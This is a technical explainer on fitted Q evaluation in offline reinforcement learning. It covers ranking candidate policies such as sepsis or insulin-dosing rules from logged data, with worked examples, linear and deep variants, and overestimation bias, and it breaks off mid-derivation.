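# Fitted Q evaluation: ranking reinforcement learning policies from logged data

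## Why rank policies without running them?

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that other rules or people made. It is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions where each one affects what happens next, such as treating a patient over several days or moving a robot arm. FQE first appeared in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). Researchers now often use it to rank candidate rules so that they need to try only the most promising ones.

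Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on the same 10,000 simulated patient records. Only the training settings differed. The neural networks had one or two hidden layers of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 units, the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) took one of two values, and training stopped after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rounds. Because the patients were simulated, Tang and Wiens could compute exactly how well each policy would do. A hospital might try one policy on real patients after careful scrutiny, but it cannot try all 96 to compare them.

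The same problem comes up with real records. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained 200 insulin-dosing policies on intensive-care data from 5,228 patients. The policies shared one network design but differed in their random seed and in which 80 percent of the training records they used. The team selected one policy with FQE and wrote that this policy still needs a prospective clinical trial.

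In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each of ten control tasks, including one in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and put it in a box. Their workflow has three steps: train policies under many settings, score each one from the logs alone, then run the *k* highest-scoring policies in the real environment. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for business software agents, ranking candidate policies by their FQE scores and sending the top *k* to online testing.

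The workflow makes sense when training is cheap and trials are expensive. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out that the balance is less clear for models with billions of parameters, because training each additional candidate is expensive. They accept that the workflow still makes sense when trials are costly or risky, as they are in most medical work.

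### States, actions, rewards and policy value

The notation follows *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022), with small changes. The state, *s*, describes the situation at one moment. In the sepsis simulator, it consists of the patient's diabetes status, heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose. The action, *a*, is the decision. In the simulator, it is one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. After each action, the patient moves to a next state, *s′*, and a number called the reward, *r*, measures how good the result was. The simulator gives +1 for survival, −1 for death and 0 at every step before the end.

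The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps ahead has weight γ^*t*. Desman and colleagues chose 0.67 for hourly insulin doses because glucose changes quickly. At that value, a reward three hours ahead counts for about 30 percent of an immediate one. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.99 for a daily decision about drugs that clear excess fluid. The only reward comes at the end, after eight days at most, so discounting reduces it only slightly.

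A policy, π, gives the action to take in each state, or the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action. The behaviour policy, π_b, is the policy that produced the logged data. In a hospital, it is a mixture of many doctors' habits, and nobody wrote down its probabilities. The offline data are the fixed set of logged transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*).

The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

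$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\text{then follow }\pi\Big]$$

Researchers use the word critic for a model, usually a neural network, that estimates a Q-function. The quantity that matters for choosing between policies is the policy value, *v*(π). It averages the Q-function over the states in which episodes begin, whose distribution is μ₀, and over the actions that the policy gives there:

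$$v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu_0}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_0)\,Q^{\pi}(s_0,a)\Big]$$

Anyone with a good estimate of *Q*^π can therefore score the policy from a sample of starting states, without a single trial run.

These definitions assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Hospital records rarely meet this assumption fully, because the measured variables capture only part of a patient's condition. Prudencio and colleagues note that most work on offline data relies on it anyway.

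### How one log yields many candidates

Tang and Wiens produced their 96 policies with fitted Q iteration (FQI), a method that Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, named and tested with regression trees. FQI turns the learning of a policy into a series of ordinary regression problems. It starts from a function *Q*₀ that equals zero everywhere. In round *k*, it computes a target for every logged transition *i*,

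$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a'),$$

and then fits a regression model that predicts *y* from the state and action. The fitted model is *Q_k*, and it supplies the targets for the next round. When the rounds end, the policy gives in each state the action with the highest fitted value. Researchers call a policy of this kind value-based.

The number of rounds determines how far ahead the model predicts rewards. After one round, it predicts only the immediate reward. In the sepsis problem, where the reward comes with survival or death, a policy based on those predictions can distinguish only between actions that might end the episode at once. After 16 rounds, the outcome can affect the predicted values of as many as 16 decisions leading up to it. More rounds don't always produce a better policy, because each round's regression error carries into the next round's targets.

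There is no reliable theoretical rule for when to stop training. Ernst and colleagues cite a bound on how far the policy after *N* rounds can fall short of the best possible one, 2γ^*N* *B*/(1−γ)², where *B* is the largest possible absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and *B* = 1, the bound drops below 0.1 only after 1,215 rounds, and it assumes the Q-functions have no regression error. They add that with some regression methods the fitted functions may never converge, so waiting for them to stop changing is not reliable either.

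Network size and learning rate matter for more familiar reasons. A small network may fail to distinguish patients who need different treatments, a large one may fit chance patterns in the records, and a low learning rate may leave the network undertrained. Taking the maximum over actions makes these errors worse, because a value-based policy picks whichever action has the highest value. A small error in the Q-function can therefore change the treatment in some state, and a change early in an episode affects everything after it.

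Training settings can greatly affect a policy's returns. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on rules for holding buses at stops, policies trained on one dataset with different settings split into a group with high returns and a group with low ones. Omi and colleagues found that tuning the settings often changes which algorithm performs best.

### Why the log contains no ready-made validation score

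Ranking models without deploying them is routine in supervised learning. A developer sets aside some labelled examples, checks each model's predictions against the labels and keeps the model with the fewest errors. The obvious analogue for treatment policies is to set aside some patient records and look at how those patients fared.

The average return in the held-out records cannot rank the candidate policies, because the outcomes in those records followed from the doctors' decisions. If a doctor gave antibiotics alone where a candidate policy would also give a vasopressor, the record shows only what happened after antibiotics alone. It does not show what the patient's blood pressure would have been an hour after the combined treatment, or any of the later states that would have followed. The average return estimates the value of the doctors' behaviour policy, so it is the same for all 96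 candidates.

Keeping only the records in which the doctors happened to agree with the candidate policy can leave too few to evaluate it. Tang and Wiens generated their logs by choosing among eight actions at random. A five-step record agrees throughout with a given deterministic policy with probability 1/8⁵, or about 1 in 33,000, so 10,000 such records would contain 0.3 matches on average. Real doctors do not choose at random, but Desman and colleagues report that the dose given in their internal test set was identical to the selected policy's only 27.3 percent of the time.

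Estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy produced has the name off-policy evaluation (OPE). FQE does it by estimating the Q-function of each candidate directly, through repeated regression. There are four other main families:

- Importance sampling reweights each logged episode by how much more or less likely it would be under the candidate, multiplying the ratio π(*a*|*s*)/π_b(*a*|*s*) over all its steps. Few episodes may keep any real weight: in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, the effective sample was 3 patients out of 2,531.
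- Model-based evaluation fits a model of the environment to the log, covering both the transitions and the rewards, and then runs the candidate inside that model.
- Occupancy-ratio methods estimate how much more often the candidate would reach each state and action than the log does, and weight the logged rewards accordingly. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this avoids multiplying ratios over time.
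- Doubly robust estimators, such as the one in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), combine an estimated Q-function with importance weights, aiming for the low variance of the former and the absence of bias of the latter.

### What counts as a good ranking

Paine and colleagues compare scores with true policy values in three ways. Absolute error is the size of the difference between a policy's estimated and true values. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the estimated order of the policies agrees with their true order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For *n* policies without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*²−1)), where *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Regret@*k* is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the best policy among the *k* ranked highest. This is how much value a team loses if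 it can try only those *k* policies.

All three need the policies' true values, so they are useful for testing OPE methods in research but not for checking a ranking in a hospital. Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes to get those values.

The metrics can disagree sharply, as an invented example with five policies makes plain. Returns in it lie between −1 and 1.

| Policy | True value | Inflated estimate | Close estimate |
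|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| E | −0.20 | 1.25 | −0.15 |

Every inflated estimate is above the highest possible return, and the mean absolute error is 1.45. Yet the estimates put the five policies in exactly the right order, so their rank correlation is 1 and their regret is zero for every *k*. The close estimates have a mean absolute error of only 0.07, but they place B above A. Their rank correlation is 0.9, and their regret@1 is 0.15 because a team with a single trial would use it on B, the second-best policy. With two trials, the team would also test A, and the regret would be zero.

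Similarly, in the sepsis experiment, Tang and Wiens found that model-based evaluation consistently underestimated the policies, scoring almost all of them close to 0, but still reached a rank correlation of 0.66.

A weakness of rank correlation is that it gives mistakes at the bottom of the list the same weight as mistakes at the top. An estimator that ranked the five policies A, E, D, C, B would have a rank correlation of 0, but it would still pick the best policy first. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) gives a similar example and argues that the coefficient can mislead when the aim is to choose a policy. For a team that can run only one or a few candidates, regret@*k* is more relevant.

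Regret measures only how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy in the set. If all the candidates are worse than current practice, a regret of zero means only that the team has found the least harmful of them. Deciding whether to replace the doctors' practice requires accurate estimates of policy value, not just a correct ranking. Desman and colleagues compared an FQE estimate of 0.0 for their chosen policy with a return of −1.29 for the clinicians in the internal test set. If all 200 estimates were too high by 1.3, the ranking would be the same, but the chosen policy would have no advantage over the clinicians.

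## How does fitted Q evaluation compute a policy's value?

FQE fits a policy's Q-function with a series of regressions that differ from those in fitted Q iteration by only one term in the target. It then averages the fitted function over a sample of starting states.

### The algorithm step by step

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, by Hoang Le, Cameron Voloshin and Yisong Yue, describes FQE in terms of costs, which a good policy keeps low, but the method works the same way with rewards. FQE needs the logged transitions, the policy π, and a family of functions for the regression to choose from, such as the functions a neural network of a given size can compute.

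1. Pick any function *Q*₀ from the family. Le and colleagues pick one at random, while theoretical papers usually start from zero.
2. For every logged transition *i*, compute the target *y_i* = *r_i* + γ*Q*_{*k*−1}(*s′_i*, π(*s′_i*)).
3. Find the function in the family that predicts *y* from the state and action with the smallest mean squared error. This function is *Q_k*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *k* reaches a chosen number *K*.
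5. Take *Q_K*(*s*, π(*s*)) as the value of each starting state *s*, and average over the starting states.

The targets of the two methods differ only in the next action:

$$\text{FQI:}\quad y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')\qquad\qquad\text{FQE:}\quad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$$

FQE is meant to estimate the value of a particular policy, so it uses the action that policy would take next, even if that action is a bad one, whereas FQI uses the action with the highest estimated value because it is meant to find a good policy.

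The target takes the next state *s′* from the log and the next action from the policy being evaluated. Because the target doesn't use the doctor's next action, FQE doesn't require the probabilities with which doctors chose their treatments, as importance sampling does. But if the policy chooses an action that the log seldom contains in states like *s′*, the regression has to extrapolate.

Because the policy appears in every regression target, each candidate policy needs its own series of regressions. *DT²* (2026), for example, uses FQE to compare a set of policies and estimates a separate Q-function for each one.

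Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities π(*a*|*s*). For them the target uses the average value of the next action:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')$$

With eight possible treatments, a computer can add up the eight terms exactly. If the actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, it can average the values of actions sampled from the policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses the exact sum for discrete actions and 64 sampled actions per next state for a set of simulated robot tasks. Even one sampled action gives a valid target, and extra samples only reduce the noise. A least-squares fit estimates the average target for each state and action, so the randomness of the samples cancels out over many transitions.

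The same method can evaluate the behaviour policy even when its action probabilities are unknown. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) does this for clinicians who set ventilators. It uses the clinician's next logged action in the target, which gives a score for the clinicians that can be compared with a learned policy's score.

### A worked example with three policies

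This invented problem has two states and is small enough to solve by hand. Every episode begins in state S. Action *a* ends the episode with reward 1, and action *b* ends it with reward 1.5. Action *c* gives no reward and leads to state L. In L, action *x* ends the episode with reward 4 or 6, equally often, and action *y* ends it with reward 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

Policy A plays *a* in S and *x* in L. Policy B plays *b* and *y*, and policy C plays *c* and *x*. The log contains every action many times. The regression model is a table with one free number for each state and action, so the least-squares fit is simply the average of the targets in each row. With *Q*₀ = 0, FQE for policy C goes like this:

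| State and action | Logged outcome | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, *a* | ends, reward 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, *b* | ends, reward 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| S, *c* | moves to L, reward 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| L, *x* | ends, reward 4 or 6 | 5 | 5 |
| L, *y* | ends, reward 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first iteration all the next-step values are zero, so every target equals the reward. Policy C plays *c* in S, so its score at this point is 0. In the second iteration the target for *c* is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because C would play *x* in L and the table now holds 5 for *x*. The values stay the same in a third iteration.

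Policies A and B end the episode with their first action, so their scores stay at 1.0 and 1.5 from the first iteration on. The final ranking is C (4.5), B (1.5), A (1.0). Stopping after one iteration would have ranked them B, A, C, with the best policy last.

Policy B would play *y* in L, so its FQE table gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for action *c* in S. FQI gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 because it uses the highest value in L. B never plays *c*, so the 1.8 does not affect its score, which comes from action *b* alone.

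The doctors' habits do not bias the result either. Suppose the logged action was *y* in nine out of ten episodes that reached L. The average discounted return after *c* in the log is then 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) = 2.07, far below what policy C would earn. FQE still estimates 4.5, because the target uses the value of *x*. The doctors' habits affect only the precision of the estimate. With only ten records of *x*, the average of their rewards has a standard error of 0.32, and C's score has a standard error of 0.28.

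### Why the number of iterations acts as a horizon

As in FQI, *k* iterations that start from zero cover the rewards of the next *k* steps, which is why policy C needed two.

For example, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a true value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. The estimate is 1 after one iteration, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 after two, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 after three. After *k* iterations it is 10 × (1 − 0.9^*k*), which is 8.78 after 20. The estimate takes 44 iterations to come within 1 percent of the true value. It would take 12 at the discount factor of 0.67 that Desman and colleagues used for insulin, and 459 at 0.99.

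When episodes are short, the number of decisions limits how many iterations are needed. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policies act once a day for at most eight days, so eight iterations are enough even with a discount factor of 0.99. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) and *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) build this limit into the algorithm by setting the Q-function to zero after the last step of the episode and working backwards, with one regression for each step.

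Stopping too early makes every estimate in the steady-reward problem too low by the same proportion, which can leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can be wrong, however, when policies earn their rewards at different times. A policy that earns nothing for 20 steps and 10 at every step after that has a true value of 12.16, which is higher than the steady policy's 10. But its estimate after 20 iterations is 0, so it ranks below the steady policy.

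The starting function matters less with each iteration. If *Q*₀ is wrong by at most *e* in any state, the first targets are wrong by at most γ*e*, because the error enters only through the discounted term. If the regressions are perfect, the error after *K* iterations is at most γ^*K* *e*. Real regressions add errors at every iteration, and the error bound in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* has a separate term for them that does not shrink with *K*.

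### The linear case

With a linear model, nobody has to iterate at all. Such a model describes each state and action by a list of numbers, or features, φ(*s*, *a*), and predicts *Q*(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀθ, where θ is a list of weights. Each FQE iteration is then an ordinary least-squares problem with a known solution:

$$\hat\theta_k=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(\hat b+\gamma\,\hat C\,\hat\theta_{k-1}\big)$$

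Here Σ̂ is the average over the log of φ(*s*, *a*)φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀ, *Ĉ* is the average of φ(*s*, *a*)φ(*s′*, *a′*)ᵀ with *a′* chosen by the policy, and *b̂* is the average of φ(*s*, *a*)*r*. Putting each round's answer into the next, starting from zero, gives a sum of powers, as Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, point out:

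$$\hat\theta_K=\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\big(\gamma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat C\big)^{j}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat b$$

If the powers shrink towards zero, the sum approaches a limit that a computer can find directly:

$$\hat\theta=\big(\hat\Sigma-\gamma\hat C\big)^{-1}\hat b$$

In the simplest case, the reward is always 1 and the only feature always equals 1, so Σ̂, *Ĉ* and *b̂* all equal 1. The partial sums of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … are again the estimates 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and the direct formula gives their limit, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

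This formula is called least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), or LSTD-Q in its version for Q-functions. In *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared LSTD-Q with FQE on a chain of 100 states, where the agent moves one state to the right or stays put with equal probability at each step. With 100,000 transitions and 90 features, both methods produced the same curve, which matched the true values. FQE needed many iterations because each one moves information back only one step along the chain.

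The direct formula sometimes works even when the powers grow and the iterations diverge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD succeeds under strictly weaker conditions than the iterative method. The direct formula is available only because the policy is fixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the equation for the best possible policy contains a maximum, which makes it nonlinear, so FQI has no such formula.

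Linear FQE is also a form of model-based evaluation. Regressing the next step's features on the current ones produces the matrix Σ̂⁻¹*Ĉ*, which is therefore a small model of the environment. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* proves that the two methods are equivalent, and Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, note that the same holds for a plain table of states and actions. In those settings, choosing between FQE and this kind of model-based estimate cannot change the ranking. With neural networks, the two methods are no longer equivalent.

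### An old idea with a recent name

The FQE target is much older than 2019. Expected SARSA, a method for learning while acting, uses the same target. After each step, it moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a small part of the way towards *r* + γΣπ(*a′*|*s′*)*Q*(*s′*, *a′*). FQE replaces these small steps with a regression over the whole log. Bradtke and Barto published least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) in 1996, and Lagoudakis and Parr extended it to Q-functions in 2003. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) traces the regression approach to papers from the mid-1990s.

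Even so, Paine and colleagues found no explicit use of the idea for off-policy evaluation before *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, probably because earlier researchers mostly wanted better policies and evaluated policies as a step toward finding them. Least-squares policy iteration, for instance, runs LSTD-Q in each round only to decide how to improve the policy.

Le and colleagues wanted to train a policy that kept certain costs below a limit, such as a driving policy that is fast but seldom brakes, and they had to check whether it met those limits without running it. FQE can use any number recorded at each step in place of the reward, so it can estimate these costs too. After training each policy, they used the same log to run FQE on the main cost and again on the constraint costs.

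Papers do not use the name fitted Q evaluation consistently. Perdomo and colleagues and *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* call the evaluation method fitted Q-iteration, while *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the name fitted Q evaluation for the learning method of Ernst and colleagues. Only the learning method has a maximum in its target. *Q-MMR* (2026) describes the evaluation method as the canonical approach to off-policy evaluation with general function families.

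### The first tests

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le and colleagues tested FQE on two simulated problems. In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross an 8 × 8 grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The log held 5,000 episodes from a policy that made many random moves. In CarRacing, the agent sees only images of the track and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. That log held about 94,000 transitions from roughly 1,500 episodes, the longest with 469 steps.

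For each problem, they estimated one policy's constraint cost with FQE, two doubly robust estimators, and per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward by the probability ratios up to that step. To see how much data each method needed, they drew random subsets of 10 to 100 percent of the transitions, 30 times at each size.

On FrozenLake, FQE did about as well as the doubly robust estimators, and its estimate converged to the true value as the subset approached the full log. On CarRacing, it was clearly more accurate than all three of the other methods.

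Importance sampling failed on CarRacing because the evaluated policy was deterministic and the episodes were long, so it usually gave every episode a weight of zero and estimated the policy's cost as 0. The errors remained large when Le and colleagues made the policy slightly random. The doubly robust estimators also failed because they needed a model of how the track images change. The team compressed each image into 32 numbers and trained a recurrent network to predict the next 32, but its predictions broke down after several steps. FQE needs neither the probability ratios used in importance sampling nor a model that predicts images.

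This evidence was early and limited. The tests used one policy per problem, so they could measure accuracy but not ranking. The doubly robust estimators also depended on a weak model. Le and colleagues mention that FQE's Q-function could replace the model in such an estimator, but their comparison did not include that combination.

They already suggested using FQE to select policies. Their training method returns a mixture of many policies, and for anyone who wants to run just one, they propose taking the policy with the best FQE estimate.

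### The version for neural networks

Fitting a large neural network to convergence in every iteration would be slow, so most deep implementations do only part of each regression. Paine and colleagues repeatedly draw a small random batch of transitions, compute the targets, and adjust the critic slightly to bring its predictions closer to the targets. They compute the targets with a second network, the target network, which is a frozen copy of the critic. After every 100 adjustments, they copy the critic's current weights into the target network.

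The adjustments between two copies correspond to one FQE iteration. Paine and colleagues ran 250,000 adjustments, or 2,500 copies. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* works on a much smaller scale, with networks of 64 or 128 units per layer and 50 or 100 iterations of 10 or 25 adjustments each. Fifty iterations are enough for a task that ends within 50 steps, but they would recover only about 40 percent of the value of a steady reward that continues indefinitely at a discount factor of 0.99, even if every regression were perfect.

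The frozen copy also prevents a bias that arises when a single network is trained to make *Q*(*s*, *a*) agree with *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) by adjusting both sides at once. Suppose that an action in state P leads equally often to state U, where the episode ends with reward 0, or to state W, where it ends with reward 10. Each of the four kinds of transition appears equally often in the log. With a discount factor of 0.9, minimising the squared gaps by adjusting both sides gives 4.5 for P, which is right, but 2.24 for U and 7.76 for W. The values of U and W move towards each other because this shrinks the gaps between them and P, even though the log contains the exact reward for each state. FQE avoids this bias because the values of U and W are fixed at 0 and 10 while it fits P.

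Chen and colleagues explain that when a regression adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation, the next state is part of both its input and its noise, and least squares is reliable only if the two are unrelated. FQE freezes the next-step value and moves it into the target, so the input is just the current state and action. On their 100-state chain, the method that adjusts both sides produced heavily biased values, while FQE and LSTD-Q matched the true values.

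#### Where episodes end

When an episode truly ends, there is no next state, so the target must be the reward alone. Paine and colleagues' code does this by setting the discount factor to zero on those transitions. Otherwise, the target would add a made-up future value to every final outcome, including deaths.

Many simulated episodes instead end because a time limit runs out while the robot is still walking. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) describes a widely used policy-training algorithm that drops the next-step value only when the episode ends in a failure state. If the time limit ends the episode, the algorithm keeps the usual target.

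Suppose the log for the steady-reward problem consists of 20-step episodes, and the state does not include the time. If the code treats every cut-off as a true end, one target in 20 lacks its next-step value. The fitted value then satisfies *Q* = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × *Q*, which gives 6.90 instead of 10. If the task really ends after 20 steps, the correct continuation value is zero, but the state has to include the time so that the regression can distinguish early steps from late ones.

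#### Keeping estimates within the possible range

Rewards usually have known limits, which also limit the values. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). In the sepsis simulator, values lie between −1 and 1. An implementation can clip its targets to the known range to keep an error in one iteration from growing without limit in later ones.

A critic's design can also limit the range of its estimates. *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (2018), a robotics paper that does not use FQE, trains a critic to predict probabilities for 60 bins spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so its estimates cannot leave that interval. The paper moves any target outside the interval onto the bins.

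Clipping only the final scores would be a mistake when ranking policies, because it would turn all five inflated estimates in the earlier table into 1 and erase their correct order.

#### Squared or distributional loss

The original algorithm minimises squared error. Paine and colleagues instead used a distributional critic, which predicts a probability for each of a set of possible returns, and trained it with cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. When they ran FQE with and without this critic on four simulated control tasks, the estimates fell in a similar range, except for a few very high outliers from the distributional version, all in runs that had stopped early.

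A year later, Chen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for distributional FQE. When the evaluated policy was close to the behaviour policy, it was the only method that beat both ordinary FQE and the best of the alternatives they tested. The two results come from different tasks, and neither is enough to decide which loss a new project should use.

Software libraries now hide most of these choices. *Off-Policy Evaluation*, in the documentation of the open-source offline reinforcement learning library d3rlpy, gives a short script that loads a trained policy and a dataset, fits an FQE critic for 100,000 steps, and reports the average value of the initial states.

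### From average returns to whole distributions

Paine and colleagues use a distributional critic but still reduce its output to a single number, the average return. Two policies with the same average can carry very different risks. For example, policy C earns a discounted return of 3.6 or 5.4 with equal probability, and FQE gives it the same value, 4.5, as a policy that earns 4.5 every time.

*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends FQE to estimate the full distribution of returns. As in FQE, each iteration computes a target for every logged transition from the previous iteration's estimates. The method takes the estimated return distribution for the next state and the policy's next action, multiplies every return in it by γ, and adds the reward. For policy C, the first iteration gives 4 or 6 with equal probability for action *x* in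 L, and the second gives 3.6 or 5.4 for action *c* in S.

The hard part is choosing how to measure the gap between a predicted distribution and its target. FQE can use squared error because its targets are numbers. Hong and colleagues identify two reasons why several familiar distances between distributions do not work.

When the estimates are distributions of returns compared by total variation distance, the iterations may fail to bring them closer together. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals 1 between a return that is always 0 and a return that is always 1. Discounting by γ = 0.9 changes the returns to 0 and 0.9, but the distance is still 1. The argument that FQE's starting error shrinks by a factor of γ each round therefore no longer applies.

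The other problem comes from seeing only one outcome per transition. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, does shrink with discounting. But if the reward for action *x* is 4 half the time and 6 the other half, every distribution that lies between 4 and 6 has the same average Wasserstein distance, 1, from the single observed outcomes. Always predicting 5 fits as well as the true even split, so the regression may lose the spread it was supposed to estimate.

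Hong and colleagues require a loss whose average over single transitions is smallest only at the true target distribution. They show that a broad family, the functional Bregman divergences, has this property, just as squared error does for averages. They also require that a small loss guarantee a small error, measured by a distance that shrinks from one round to the next. Their methods based on these requirements outperformed existing ones in simulations on linear control problems and Atari games.

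The ventilation study had already applied a distributional approach to clinical data. Alongside ordinary FQE, it fitted quantiles of the return (the levels that the return stays below with given probabilities). It still used the average return to select a policy, choosing the one with the highest estimated value among the tenth of saved policies whose states and actions best matched the log.

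## Why not rank policies by the Q-values they were trained with?

To rank *K* candidates with FQE, a team fits one critic per candidate and reduces each critic to a score, usually the average value of the starting states. It then keeps the top-scoring candidate or the top *k*.

d3rlpy's *Offline Policy Selection*, a tutorial for the library, does this for three saved versions of a policy that balances a pole on a simulated cart. The versions come from the first, fifth and tenth stages of training, each stage lasting 10,000 steps. In the simulator they earned 17.5, 200.0 and 107.5, so the last version was not the best. The FQE scores correlate with the ranks of these returns. According to the tutorial, FQE usually works for ranking policies with discrete actions, while continuous actions seem to need some tuning of FQE's own settings.

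Ranking value-based policies by the Q-values they were trained with works badly. On the 96 sepsis policies, Tang and Wiens found a rank correlation below 0.3 for this method, against 0.89 for FQE. The method takes the Q-function that FQI or a similar algorithm produced while training the policy and averages its highest value in each starting state. This takes almost no time because it doesn't require fitting new critics.

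### How the maximum inflates the values

FQI's target contains the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0 in some state, and that the Q-function's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. That average is 0.85 with three actions and 0.56 with two. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

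The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random or independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves this for *m* actions with the same true value, when the errors in their estimates add up to zero but are not all zero. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least √(*C*/(*m*−1)), where *C* is the average squared error. With ten actions and *C* = 1, the excess is at least 1/3.

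The bias shrinks when the actions' true values differ. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by only about 0.2, because the best action usually has the highest estimate even without a lucky error. The bias also shrinks when the errors of different actions are positively correlated.

Repeated regression makes the bias accumulate. In an invented long-running task, every state offers ten actions that earn 0 on average and don't affect the next state, so every policy is worth 0. The log's only error is in its average reward for each state and action, which has a standard error of 0.1. After one round of FQI, the highest estimated value in a state averages 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.9, it averages 0.53 after four rounds, 1.25 after 16 and 1.49 after 32, and it approaches 1.54.

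Candidates that differ only in when training stopped would therefore get different scores, and the longest-trained one would rank first although all of them are equally good. A bias that was the same for every candidate would not change the ranking, as the inflated estimates in the earlier table showed. But candidates in a real comparison differ in settings that affect the bias, such as network size. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to points on a smooth curve and found that a more flexible polynomial matched the points better but had larger errors between them, which led to more overestimation.

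They also found the effect in deep Q-networks (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning, on six Atari games. The networks' value estimates ended well above the discounted returns that the trained policies earned. The games are deterministic, so noise in the environment cannot be the cause. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the next action with one network and estimates that action's value with another. In DQN the second network is only an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial. FQE separates choosing actions from valuing them more fully, because the critic that values the policy's actions was not used to train the policy.

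### What FQE on the same log cannot remove

In the simplest setting, a table with one entry for each state and action, the bias remains if FQE uses the same log as FQI, even though the FQE target contains no maximum.

Let r̂(*s*, *a*) be the average logged reward for a state and action, and P̂(*s′*|*s*, *a*) the share of logged transitions that led to *s′*. When FQI has fully converged, another round changes nothing, so its table satisfies

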